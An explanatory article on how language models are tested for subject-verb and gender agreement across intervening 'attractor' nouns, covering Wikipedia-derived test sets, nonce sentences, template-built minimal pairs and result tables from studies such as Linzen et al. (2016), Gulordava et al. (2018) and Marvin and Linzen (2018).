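# Testing language models on agreement across attractor nouns

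## Agreement, attractor nouns and the idea of the test

Agreement is the requirement that one word match another in a grammatical feature such as number or gender. English has little agreement, but its present-tense verbs take one form with a singular subject and another with a plural subject. So "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table" are grammatical, while "the keys is on the table" is not. Over the past decade, researchers have used this kind of agreement to test language models, the systems that predict text word by word and underlie today's chatbots.

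The test uses sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and its verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, but the verb must be plural to match "keys". If a model rates "are" as more probable than "is" after "cabinet", it has not simply copied the number of the last noun. It may have followed the structure of the sentence, or it may have relied on simpler cues from word order and word frequency. Much of the research on the test tries to distinguish these explanations.

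### Subject heads and attractors

The subject of that sentence is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet". Linguists call "keys" the head of the subject, or subject head, because it determines the verb's form and the rest of the phrase only modifies it. Any noun between the subject head and the verb is an intervening noun, whether it is singular or plural. Any number of words can come between the subject head and the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the first large study of the question, gives the example "the building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", which has ten words between the two.

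Test sentences need a verb whose form shows whether the subject is singular or plural. Because "fell" is the same in "the key fell" and "the keys fell", the verb has to be in the present tense or be "was" or "were", the only past-tense pair in English that still marks number.

Gender agreement works the same way. Gender here means a grammatical class of nouns and usually has nothing to do with sex. In French, "le toit de la maison est vert" means "the roof of the house is green". "Toit" (roof) is masculine, so the adjective is "vert". The feminine form "verte" would match "maison" (house), which is nearer to the adjective but is not the head of the subject.

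"Cabinet" and "maison" are attractors in these sentences. The term comes from psycholinguistics. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) explains that such nouns "attract" the agreement away from the grammatical subject. An attraction error is a verb form that matches the attractor instead of the subject head. People make these errors too, in speech and in carefully edited newspapers. Wagers, Lau and Phillips give an example based on a remark by Ronald Reagan in 1982: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand."

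Papers on language models define "attractor" differently. Linzen and colleagues reserve it for an intervening noun of the opposite number. *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) applies it to every intervening noun, so "boat" counts as an attractor in "the cat on the boat" although both nouns are singular. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) uses "distractor nouns" for nouns of the opposite number, but in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) the distractors are adverbs. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) call intervening nouns that share the subject head's number "helpful nouns". If a paper counts helpful nouns as attractors, its score for "sentences with two attractors" includes some easy sentences and is not comparable with a score that leaves them out.

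From here on, an attractor is a noun with the opposite number or gender to the subject head. It usually stands between the subject head and the verb, but it can also come before both. In "the farmer that the parents love", the verb "love" agrees with "parents", and "farmer" is the attractor.

### Two rules that usually give the same answer

A model could have learned either of two obvious rules from text. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) calls them AGREE-SUBJECT, under which the verb agrees with the head of its subject, and AGREE-RECENT, the nearest-noun rule, under which the verb agrees with the last noun before it.

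| Beginning of the sentence | Agree with the subject head | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are |
| The roses in the vase by the chairs … | are | are |

Agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun give the same verb after "the key" and "the keys to the cabinets", so no amount of such text could show which rule a model has learned. The rules give different verbs when the two nouns differ in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet". The sentence about roses that Linzen and colleagues use could mislead anyone building a test. It contains an attractor, "vase", but the noun nearest the verb is the plural "chairs", so the nearest-noun rule still gives the right verb. For this reason, *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs*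 uses only sentences in which every intervening noun is an attractor.

The subject-head rule needs hierarchical structure, in which phrases sit inside other phrases. Brackets can show this structure: [the keys [to [the cabinet]]] are on the table. "Cabinet" is in a phrase nested inside the subject, so it has no bearing on the verb. The subject head is easy to find with the brackets in place, but as *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) points out, it is far from clear how to find it from the sequence of words alone.

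A rule based only on the order of the nouns, such as "agree with the first noun", cannot always give the right verb form, although this one does get "the keys to the cabinet are" right. Two beginnings adapted from a set that Linzen and colleagues constructed show why: "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". The next verb should be plural after the first, to agree with "toys" ("the toys of the boy are"), but singular after the second, to agree with "boy" ("the toys that the boy likes"). Because both beginnings have the same nouns in the same order, any such rule would give them the same verb form and get one wrong.

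Adding an exception for the word "that" is not enough, because English often drops it, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are". A rule about phrases covers all these cases without exceptions. A model that passes on "the keys to the cabinet" has not used the nearest-noun rule there, but it could still be using the first noun, so a good score on such sentences does not show that it follows the rule about phrases.

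The distance between subject and verb seems to matter less than which words separate them. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms* tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A prepositional phrase between subject and verb weakened the model's preference for the correct verb form, while two adverbs, which added the same number of tokens, had little effect. The phrase weakened the preference whether its noun was singular or plural, so the nearest-noun rule cannot fully explain the effect.

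### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", in the example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use, "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For common English words the difference is small.) The agreement test needs nothing beyond these probabilities. A model passes on the cabinet sentence if

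P(are | the keys to the cabinet) > P(is | the keys to the cabinet).

The model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. If "are" is correct and has a probability of 0.03, and "is" has 0.01, the model passes even if it gives "in" a higher probability than both. The two verb forms produce a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that word, one grammatical and one not. Researchers call this approach targeted syntactic evaluation, after *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018).

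Three kinds of model come up repeatedly in this literature. The early studies mostly tested LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network: it reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward, in the form of a list of numbers. At each word it updates the memory by

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t,

where c_{t−1} is the old memory, g_t is new information from the current word and the network's previous state, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates f_t and i_t hold values between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new information enters. Jurafsky and Martin motivate this design with an agreement problem. In "the flights the airline was canceling were full", predicting "was" is easy, since "airline" comes just before it. Predicting "were" requires the network to hold on to the plural of "flights" while the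 singular "airline" goes by. The gates make that possible, but only training can set them so that it happens.

A left-to-right transformer uses components called attention heads instead of a running memory of this kind. At each position, the heads compute a weight for that position and every earlier one, then combine information from those positions according to the weights. When the model predicts the verb after "the keys to the cabinet", it can draw on "keys" directly, however far back the word is. Whether it gives more weight to "keys" than to "cabinet" again depends on training. Left-to-right models are the most common language models in use today.

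Masked transformers, such as BERT, the best known, attend to words in both directions. In training, BERT's developers picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of them with a blank marker, and the model learned to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin note that such models are not used to generate text. To test one on agreement, a researcher blanks out the verb and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" in the gap. The researcher also has to make sure that the words after the gap don't reveal the verb's number. In "the lawyers near the judge ___ themselves", the word "themselves" shows that the verb is plural, so the model could get the number right without using the subject.

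### Why average prediction quality hides the question

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which says how well it predicts a text that it did not see in training. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the formula for a text of N words:

PPL = p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per word. A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among 50 words each time. Lower is better, and models with lower perplexity also match human reading behaviour better, for instance how long people's eyes rest on a word. But a sentence can be grammatical and still very improbable, as in Noam Chomsky's standard example, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

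The bigger problem for agreement is that attractors are rare. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of the subject-verb dependencies in the 2016 study's Wikipedia corpus had no attractor, and only 0.25% had three or more. Where there is no attractor, every intervening noun has the same number as the subject head. A model that only followed the nearest-noun rule would therefore get about 95% of these verbs right, perhaps slightly more.

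Perplexity dilutes the hard cases further, because it averages over all words, not just verbs. Suppose a text has twenty words and one agreement dependency per sentence. One dependency in twenty has an attractor, so the verbs that matter are one word in 400. If a model goes from near certainty about the number of those verbs to guessing, the probability of each correct form halves. Perplexity is then multiplied by 2^(1/400), a rise of 0.17%, from 50 to about 50.09. If the model fails this way only on verbs with three or more attractors, perplexity rises to about 50.004, which no one comparing two models would notice.

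Linzen describes two comparisons from 2018 in which real models showed the same gap between perplexity and agreement accuracy. In one, by Tran and colleagues, a model built only from attention was better than a recurrent network at predicting the average word but made three times as many errors on dependencies with four attractors. In the other, Kuncoro and colleagues replaced a recurrent network with one that explicitly modelled syntax. This reduced errors on sentences with multiple attractors, but accuracy on those sentences again did not correlate with the probability that a model gave to a randomly sampled sentence. Two comparisons of older models cannot show how often the two measures diverge, but they are enough to rule out using perplexity in place of an agreement test.

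The alternative is to choose the sentences deliberately. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses 700 minimal pairs for each number of attractors from zero to three, so sentences with three attractors make up a quarter of the test instead of a fraction of a percent. Scores broken down by number of attractors look quite different from an overall average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), drawing on studies published between 2018 and 2024, describes language models as good at predicting the verb in simple sentences and worse when an attractor intervenes. They also take longer in training to reach their best performance on sentences with attractors.

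## Taking test sentences from real text

The first large agreement tests used sentences people had already written. English Wikipedia contains millions of present-tense verbs, nearly all in the correct form, so researchers can collect test sentences without writing any. Linzen and colleagues built their 2016 study this way, and most later tests on real text use some version of their procedure.

### From a Wikipedia sentence to a test item

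The procedure has six steps:

1. Find a verb in the present tense and note whether it is singular or plural. The writer's own choice serves as the right answer. Linzen and colleagues took only sentences of fewer than 50 words and, where a sentence had several such verbs, picked one at random.
2. Cut the sentence off just before the verb, which leaves a beginning such as "the keys to the cabinet".
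3. Run a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, to find the subject head.
4. Count the nouns between the subject head and the verb, and note which of them are attractors.
5. To measure the effect of several attractors, keep only sentences whose intervening nouns all have the same number. This rules out "the roses in the vase by the chairs", where "chairs" could offset the attractor.
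6. Give a language model the beginning and compare the probabilities of the two forms of the verb that the writer used, for instance "write" and "writes".

The correct answer comes from the verb itself, and the parser only sorts the test sentences by difficulty. A parsing mistake therefore puts a sentence in the wrong group but doesn't change the correct answer.

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia. They trained on 9% of them (about 121,500), used 1% to decide when to stop training, and kept the remaining 1.21 million for testing. They needed a large test set because the interesting constructions are rare.

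### Training a network to predict the verb's number

Linzen and colleagues first wanted to know whether an LSTM could learn the agreement rule, so they started with the most favourable conditions. Their main network read the beginning of a sentence and answered "singular" or "plural". It was trained only on this task, not as a language model. It was small, with 50 units and 50 numbers to represent each word. It had no access to spelling, including the plural "-s", so it had to learn from the training examples which nouns were plural. Words outside the 10,000 most frequent, including about 7% of the subjects, appeared only as part-of-speech labels, which distinguish singular from plural.

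For comparison, the researchers trained two baseline LSTMs that received only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order, so "the keys to the cabinet" became "keys cabinet". One received only common nouns, and the other also received pronouns and names. Without words like "to" and "that", a network has very little information about which noun is the subject head. Any advantage of the full network over these baselines must therefore come from the words the baselines did not receive.

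The full network got the number wrong in 0.83% of the test sentences. The baselines' error rates were 4.2% with common nouns only and 4.5% with all nouns, which is about five times as high but still low, because most sentences have no attractor.

The differences were much larger on sentences whose last intervening noun was an attractor. On these, the full network's error rate was 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural subjects, compared with 0.7% and 1.4% when the last intervening noun had the same number as the subject. The nearest-noun rule would get every attractor sentence wrong, and the noun-only baselines got 46.4% (common nouns) and 40% (all nouns) wrong. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while the baselines' rates reached up to 84%, far worse than chance. Distance alone had little effect, since accuracy hardly fell even with 15 words between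 subject and verb when no nouns intervened.

The network made more errors when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb. In sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun, Linzen and colleagues found an error rate of 3.2% when the intervening words contained no relative clause and 9.9% when they contained one that began with a word such as "that". The rate rose to 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are". Always answering "singular" would give a 32% error rate on the whole corpus, so on these sentences the network did only slightly better than a rule that ignores the sentence. It had learned something about structure, but it relied heavily on words that mark where a clause begins.

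### Why next-word training looked insufficient

A network given the right answer for 121,500 verbs is directly supervised on agreement, unlike a language model. Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of LSTM on four tasks to find out how much this supervision mattered.

| Training task | What the network receives in training | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The sentence up to the verb, with the verb's number as the answer | 0.83% |
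| Verb inflection | The same, plus the singular form of the coming verb | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | Whole sentences, half with the verb's number flipped, labelled grammatical or not | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | Ordinary sentences, with the next word to predict | 6.78% |

In the verb inflection task, the network was given the verb, so it could use meaning to identify the subject. In "people from the capital often eat pizza", only "people" is a plausible subject for "eat". Knowing the verb reduced errors only from 0.83% to 0.8%, so meaning seems to have added little once a network was trained directly on number. In the grammaticality task, the training labels showed only whether a sentence contained an error, not where it was, but the network still beat the noun-only baselines.

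The language model made eight times as many errors as the number-prediction network. It did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors, which means that the attractors were biasing it towards the wrong verb form.

A language model with 50 units may be too small to predict every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary, so Linzen and colleagues also tested a large model from Google, then among the best available. It had 1.04 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and more than 300 times as many units as theirs, and it was trained on a billion words of text. Each sentence took about five seconds to process, so they sampled 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With one attractor, the Google model got 28.5% of sentences wrong, and the small language model got 32.6% of the same sentences wrong. With four attractors, the Google model still did worse than always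 answering "singular".

They concluded that training on next-word prediction "is not by itself sufficient" for learning such dependencies, and recommended adding direct training on grammar. They also thought the result made these networks less plausible as models of how children learn a language.

Evidence against this conclusion appeared within a year. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, applied the method to about 24 million examples and trained a language model much smaller than Google's. When they compared the two forms of the verb in the text, as the 2016 study had done, their model was far more accurate than Google's. But its vocabulary contained only the 100 most common words, with part-of-speech labels replacing all the others. Bernardy and Lappin acknowledged that this introduces an element of supervision, because the labels direct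 the model towards grammatical patterns. Their result left open whether a model could learn agreement from ordinary words.

### Nonce sentences and the 2018 reversal

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and two colleagues showed that it could. They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, without explicitly teaching them about grammatical number, and changed the test in two ways.

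The researchers took their sentences from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, and used a program to find the agreement patterns. The program collected pairs of word classes that the annotation linked, with at least three words between them. It kept a pattern only if the two words agreed in number every time and there were at least ten singular and ten plural examples. The search found 21 patterns in Russian, 18 in Hebrew, eight in Italian and two in English. One English pattern links a subject to its verb across a clause, as in "the girl the boys like is". The other links two verbs that share a subject, as in "it presents the case for marriage equality and states". In this second example, the model can take the number from "presents" without finding the head of the subject.

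The second change kept models from relying on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues therefore made nine nonce sentences from each original by replacing every content word (noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name or numeral) with a random one of the same part of speech and the same grammatical features. They left words like "the", "for" and "and" in place. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model must then choose "finds" over "find" without help from the words' meanings or from which words usually occur together.

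They compared the LSTMs with three simpler methods. One always chose the verb form that was more frequent in the training text. Another counted sequences of up to five words. The third was an LSTM that could use similarities between words but was given only five words at a time. The table gives the accuracy of two of these methods and of the full LSTM. The first figure in each pair is for original sentences and the second is for nonce sentences.

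| Language | Original sentences in the test | More frequent form | LSTM with a five-word window | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 65.9% / 42.5% | 70.2% / 58.2% | 81.0% / 74.1% |
| Italian | 119 | 54.6% / 54.1% | 81.8% / 78.0% | 92.1% / 85.5% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8% / 63.1% | 90.9% / 77.5% | 94.7% / 80.8% |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2% / 54.0% | 91.5% / 85.7% | 96.1% / 88.8% |

The full LSTM did best in every language, and its accuracy on nonce sentences stayed well above that of the frequency rule. Counting word sequences was nearly useless on nonce sentences, with 43.4% accuracy in English. On nonce sentences, the full LSTM led the five-word version by 16 percentage points in English and 7.5 in Italian, but by only about three in Hebrew and Russian. In those two languages, the last few words before the verb must often have been enough to choose the right form.

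The English averages also hide a large effect of meaning, because changes on two sentence patterns partly cancelled out. On the subject-verb pattern, accuracy fell from 89.6% on original sentences to 68.7% on nonce sentences. On the pattern with two verbs, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, mostly because random replacement happened to remove many of the ambiguities in the originals. In "if you have any questions or need/needs", for example, "needs" can be a second noun alongside "questions".

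To see how hard the sentences were for people, the researchers gave the whole Italian test to native speakers recruited online, who read the beginning of each sentence and chose between the two forms. The speakers were right on 94.5% of original sentences and 88.4% of nonce sentences. The LSTM scored 2.4 points lower than they did on the originals and 2.9 points lower on the nonce sentences. People also do worse when a sentence makes no sense, so a drop on nonce sentences does not by itself show that a model lacks the agreement rule.

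Gulordava and colleagues challenged the 2016 conclusion most directly, by testing their English language model on the 2016 sentences. They used a sample of 2,000 sentences with up to two attractors and all the usable sentences with three (1,329) or four (347), then removed 187 that had appeared in their training text. Their model made far fewer errors than Google's and came close to the 2016 network that was trained directly on number. The comparison is not exact, because the Google model had been tested on a different sample, and Gulordava and colleagues used only sentences whose words, from subject to verb, were all in their model's vocabulary. However, the gap was probably too wide to be explained by differences in sampling. In 2018, Yogatama and colleagues and Kuncoro and colleagues also reported high accuracy on the 2016 sentences.

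It is less clear why the Google model did so badly. Size can't be the reason, since the 2018 networks had at most 650 units per layer and the Google model had 8,192. Gulordava and colleagues pointed to careful tuning of the training settings but left the details to later work. The training text may also have contributed, since their model was trained on Wikipedia, where the test sentences came from, while the Google model was trained on news. But that can't fully explain the result, because the small 2016 language model was also trained on Wikipedia.

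They also found that, across 68 versions of the LSTM per language, those with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement. The correlation ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. This is consistent with the comparisons in which lower perplexity did not go with better agreement, because those were between different kinds of network rather than versions of the same kind.

Linzen's view changed accordingly. In *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research, he and Marco Baroni wrote that word prediction alone can teach networks "a substantial amount" about long-distance agreement, though not perfect command of syntax.

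### Weaknesses of sentences from real text

Because attractors are rare, even an accurate parser can put many easy sentences in the group meant to be hard. Suppose that 5% of sentences have an attractor, and that the parser wrongly reports one in 1% of the others. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, it would add 95 sentences to the 500 that really have an attractor, so about 16% of the "attractor" group would have none. A model's error rate on the group will then look lower than it should. The problem is worse for sentences with three or four attractors, which are even rarer.

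Hand-annotated treebanks avoid most of these mistakes but are small. *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021) examines a French pattern in which a participle agrees with an object that comes before it. A treebank yielded 104 examples, while automatic parsing of a larger body of text yielded 68,794. When the researchers applied the automatic method to the treebank's sentences, it found 102 of the 104. The method therefore seems to miss few examples, but this test does not show how many it wrongly includes. The larger set was also mostly easy. Giving the participle the same number as the last noun was correct in 88.6% of cases, and only 3,149 sentences could not be solved by any of the four simple rules the researchers tried.

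Gulordava and colleagues had 41 original sentences in English, so each sentence is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on a score of 81% is about ±12 points. The nine nonce versions of each sentence add less certainty than nine unrelated sentences would, because all nine have the same structure. The English scores show that the LSTM did better than the frequency rule on nonce sentences, but they are too imprecise for ranking models of similar quality.

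Real sentences also contain verbs whose number a reader could not predict. Linzen and colleagues examined 200 of the errors that their number-prediction network made most consistently. In "Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks", nothing before the verb shows whether "aircraft" is singular or plural. In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", the writer treated a plural phrase as a single amount, so the network's plural prediction counted as an error. Other errors involved words that a count of attractors would leave out. After "the ship that the player drives", the network predicted a plural verb, possibly because it processed "drives" as a plural noun.

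Nonce sentences can introduce new ambiguities. One Italian example was "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale/i" (roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian"). The test required the singular "pedonale", to match "orto" (orchard). Both the speakers and the model preferred the plural "pedonali", which is equally grammatical and gives "an orchard of truly pedestrian rules". In the original sentence, the meaning would normally show which noun the adjective modifies, but the random replacement had removed that clue.

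Many nonce sentences may not be grammatical. The 2018 procedure matched parts of speech but ignored which verbs can take an object, so it produced sentences like "it stays the shuttle". In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to new sentences and asked trained annotators to judge the results. The annotators accepted about 36% of the English sentences, 9.5% of the German and none of the French. A stricter procedure, which uses a word only in grammatical contexts where it occurs elsewhere in the treebank, raised these figures to 78%, 73% and 87%.

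The samples were small (39 English, 153 German and 30 French sentences), and neither German nor French was in the 2018 study. The annotators also judged whole sentences, while the agreement test stops at the verb, so some of the faults they found would not affect the test. For example, "It stays the shuttle … and finds" is odd, but "finds" is still the only form that matches "it". The low figures matter more for comparisons between original and nonce scores. If a model does worse on nonce sentences, part of the drop may come from broken grammar elsewhere in the sentence rather than from the loss of meaning.

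Original sentences have the opposite fault, since a model can use meaning and familiar word combinations to answer correctly. Bernardy and Lappin found that their number-prediction networks did better with a vocabulary of 10,000 words than with one of 100 words plus part-of-speech labels. They had expected the labels to make the agreement pattern easier to learn. One explanation they considered is that a larger vocabulary gives clues about which noun suits which verb.

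By 2019 BERT had done substantially better than the LSTMs on both the 2016 and the 2018 sentences. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, then made nonce sentences that were harder because every intervening noun was an attractor. They also tested each construction separately. BERT did well when the subject and verb were in the same clause with nothing between them, but with one attractor its accuracy fell close to chance. It did much better on real Wikipedia sentences with the same constructions, often better than on meaningful sentences that researchers had written for testing. Since BERT had trained on Wikipedia, Lasri and colleagues suspected that it had partly memorised the word patterns. The good results on the 2018 nonce sentences had therefore depended partly on which constructions the treebanks supplied.

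Researchers still extract tests from treebanks, now on a much larger scale. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. To make each pair, a program finds a subject and its verb in a treebank, looks up the verb's other forms in a dictionary of inflections, and swaps in one that breaks the agreement. To stop easy sentences from dominating, the program takes at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement in a language and favours sentences with rare properties, including attractors.

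Five large models without chat training scored between 98.6% and 99.5% on the English pairs, so the average English score is now of little use for comparing large models. Attractors still have a measurable effect. Across languages, the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences narrowed when an intervening word had the opposite feature and widened when it had the same feature. The number of words between subject and verb did not have the harmful effect the researchers had expected.

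Jumelet and colleagues could do only limited spot checks across their languages, so the quality of their pairs depends on the treebank annotation. Their sampling also can't supply constructions that writers hardly ever use. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* uses sentences built from templates because most natural sentences are grammatically simple.

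## Building test sentences from templates

A template fixes the structure of a sentence and leaves slots for the words. A program fills the slots from word lists, so it can produce thousands of sentences with an attractor in a known place, whereas a hand-annotated corpus may supply a few dozen. Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen built an agreement test this way for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* in 2018, and several later studies reuse or adapt their templates.

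### A small grammar that produces minimal pairs

Their template for agreement across a prepositional phrase, with a person as the subject, comes to this:

- Sentence → "the" + subject head + preposition + "the" + second noun + verb
- Subject head → author(s), pilot(s), farmer(s) or one of seven other nouns
- Preposition → near, behind, next to, in front of, across from, to the side of
- Second noun → parent(s), chef(s), minister(s) or one of seven other nouns
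- Verb → laugh(s), smile(s), swim(s), or "is/are" with tall, old, young or short

The program picks a word for every slot, makes each noun singular or plural, and writes the sentence once with each verb form. One result is the minimal pair "the farmer near the parents smiles" and "the farmer near the parents smile". The program put "farmer" in the subject slot, so finding the subject head doesn't require a parser. The lists allow 10 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 4,200 choices of words, and each choice comes in four combinations of singular and plural, so 33 entries produce 16,800 pairs.

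Marvin and Linzen generated every combination of words their templates allowed. They wanted to limit clues from meaning but did not use nonce sentences. They kept nouns for people and things in separate lists, each with its own verbs, to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs". Besides subject-verb agreement, the test covers reflexive pronouns ("the senators embarrassed themselves") and words such as "ever" that need a negative word before them.

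The paper reports about 350,000 sentence pairs in total. Its counts for the separate constructions add up to about 337,000, but these seem to be counts of single sentences. For example, ten subjects, two grammatical numbers and seven verbs make 140 pairs for simple agreement, but the paper lists 280. The true total may be nearer 170,000 pairs.

### Why the test needs all four combinations

If a test contained only sentences like "the farmer near the parents smiles", with a singular subject and a plural attractor, a model that always chose the singular verb would get every one right. That model would get sentences with plural subjects and singular attractors wrong, so the test needs those too. It also needs sentences in which both nouns are singular or both are plural, to show how the model does with the same words and sentence length when there is no attractor.

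The table gives the percentage of correct choices that some simple rules would produce in each condition.

| Rule for choosing the verb | farmer … parent | farmer … parents | farmers … parent | farmers … parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the subject head | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always singular | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always plural | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
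| Agree with the nearest noun | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Plural if either noun is plural | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

Always choosing the singular, following the nearest noun, and guessing at random all average 50%, so you need the scores for each condition to distinguish them. Even an average well above 50% is not reliable evidence that a model uses sentence structure, since a rule that picks the plural whenever the sentence contains a plural noun gets 75%.

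*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* builds part of this comparison into the scoring. Its agreement items, adapted from the 2018 templates, count as correct only if the model chooses the right verb after both "the farmer near the clerks" and "the farmers near the clerk". Random choice passes 25% of items. A model that always prefers the same verb form passes none. (The paper gives 50% for such a model, but that is the model's score when each comparison is counted separately.) The nearest-noun rule also passes none, so the stricter score rules out both shortcuts, but it doesn't show which one a failing model used.

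Some researchers still test every combination of singular and plural for the two nouns. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, used eight versions of each sentence, four with the correct verb and four with the incorrect one. Other current tests omit some conditions. The template in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* uses 40 subject nouns, 88 attractor nouns and 180 verb pairs, but every prepositional phrase it adds after the subject contains an attractor. If a model's accuracy falls as phrases are added, that template alone can't show whether the attractors or the extra length caused the fall.

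### The results from 2018

Marvin and Linzen trained three models on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. The simplest was a 5-gram model, which counts sequences of up to five words and falls back on shorter ones when the longer sequence was not in the training text. The second was an LSTM with the settings Gulordava and colleagues used. The third was an LSTM that also learned to give each word a detailed grammatical label describing how it combines with its neighbours. A model got a pair right if it gave the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the whole ungrammatical one.

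For comparison, 100 people recruited online saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one. Each person judged 76 pairs. The researchers excluded 16 people who made more than one mistake on ten simple agreement pairs. This must have raised the human score on simple agreement a little, because they excluded people for mistakes on the same kind of sentence.

| Construction | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People |
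|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the author laughs | 79% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| In a clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | the bankers knew the officer smiles | 79% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Two verbs, close together | the senator smiles and laughs | 51% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Two verbs, far apart | the manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows | 50% | 61% | 81% | 82% |
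| Across a prepositional phrase | the farmer near the parents smiles | 50% | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | the officers that love the skater smile | 50% | 56% | 74% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents love swims | 50% | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| Inside an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love swims | 50% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
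| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents love swims | 50% | 71% | 81% | 79% |

The LSTM did almost as well as people on simple agreement, scoring 94% to their 96%. It scored 57% across a prepositional phrase and 50% across an object relative clause, while people scored 85% on both. Training on grammatical labels helped with most of the longer constructions but hardly at all with object relative clauses.

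The 5-gram model has many scores of 50% because the design is balanced. Each verb form is correct in exactly half of the pairs, so a model whose choice does not depend on the subject averages 50%. The pairs with "ever" lacked this balance. In those pairs, a model had to choose "no students have ever lived here" over "most students have ever lived here". The 5-gram model scored 6%, probably because "most students" is more common than "no students".

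These scores are weak evidence about the limits of LSTMs. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained a carefully tuned LSTM with three layers instead of two and about the same total size, also on Wikipedia. It did much better on the same test. They trained it on separate sentences rather than continuous text, which may have given it an advantage because separate sentences are closer to the test. The model remained weak on object relative clauses even when they added direct training on incorrect verb forms. With eight times as many of these clauses in the training text, accuracy on them still stayed below accuracy on subject relative clauses.

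### Opening up the 50% average

The next table splits some of the 2018 averages into the four conditions. It covers only sentences about people, and those with a clause include the word "that". "First" and "second" refer to the order of the nouns.

| Test | Both singular | First singular, second plural | First plural, second singular | Both plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, across a prepositional phrase | 85% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
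| LSTM, across an object relative clause | 83% | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| People, across an object relative clause | 96% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM, inside an object relative clause | 73% | 91% | 81% | 87% |
| People, inside an object relative clause | 94% | 72% | 73% | 76% |

Across a prepositional phrase, the LSTM's accuracies were close to the nearest-noun rule's 100, 0, 0 and 100%. It usually made attraction errors, choosing the verb that matched the wrong noun in 92% of the sentences with a plural attractor and 67% of those with a singular one. Its average accuracy of 57% doesn't show this pattern and could be mistaken for slightly better than random guessing. Reflexive pronouns across a relative clause gave similar results (82, 10, 33 and 93%).

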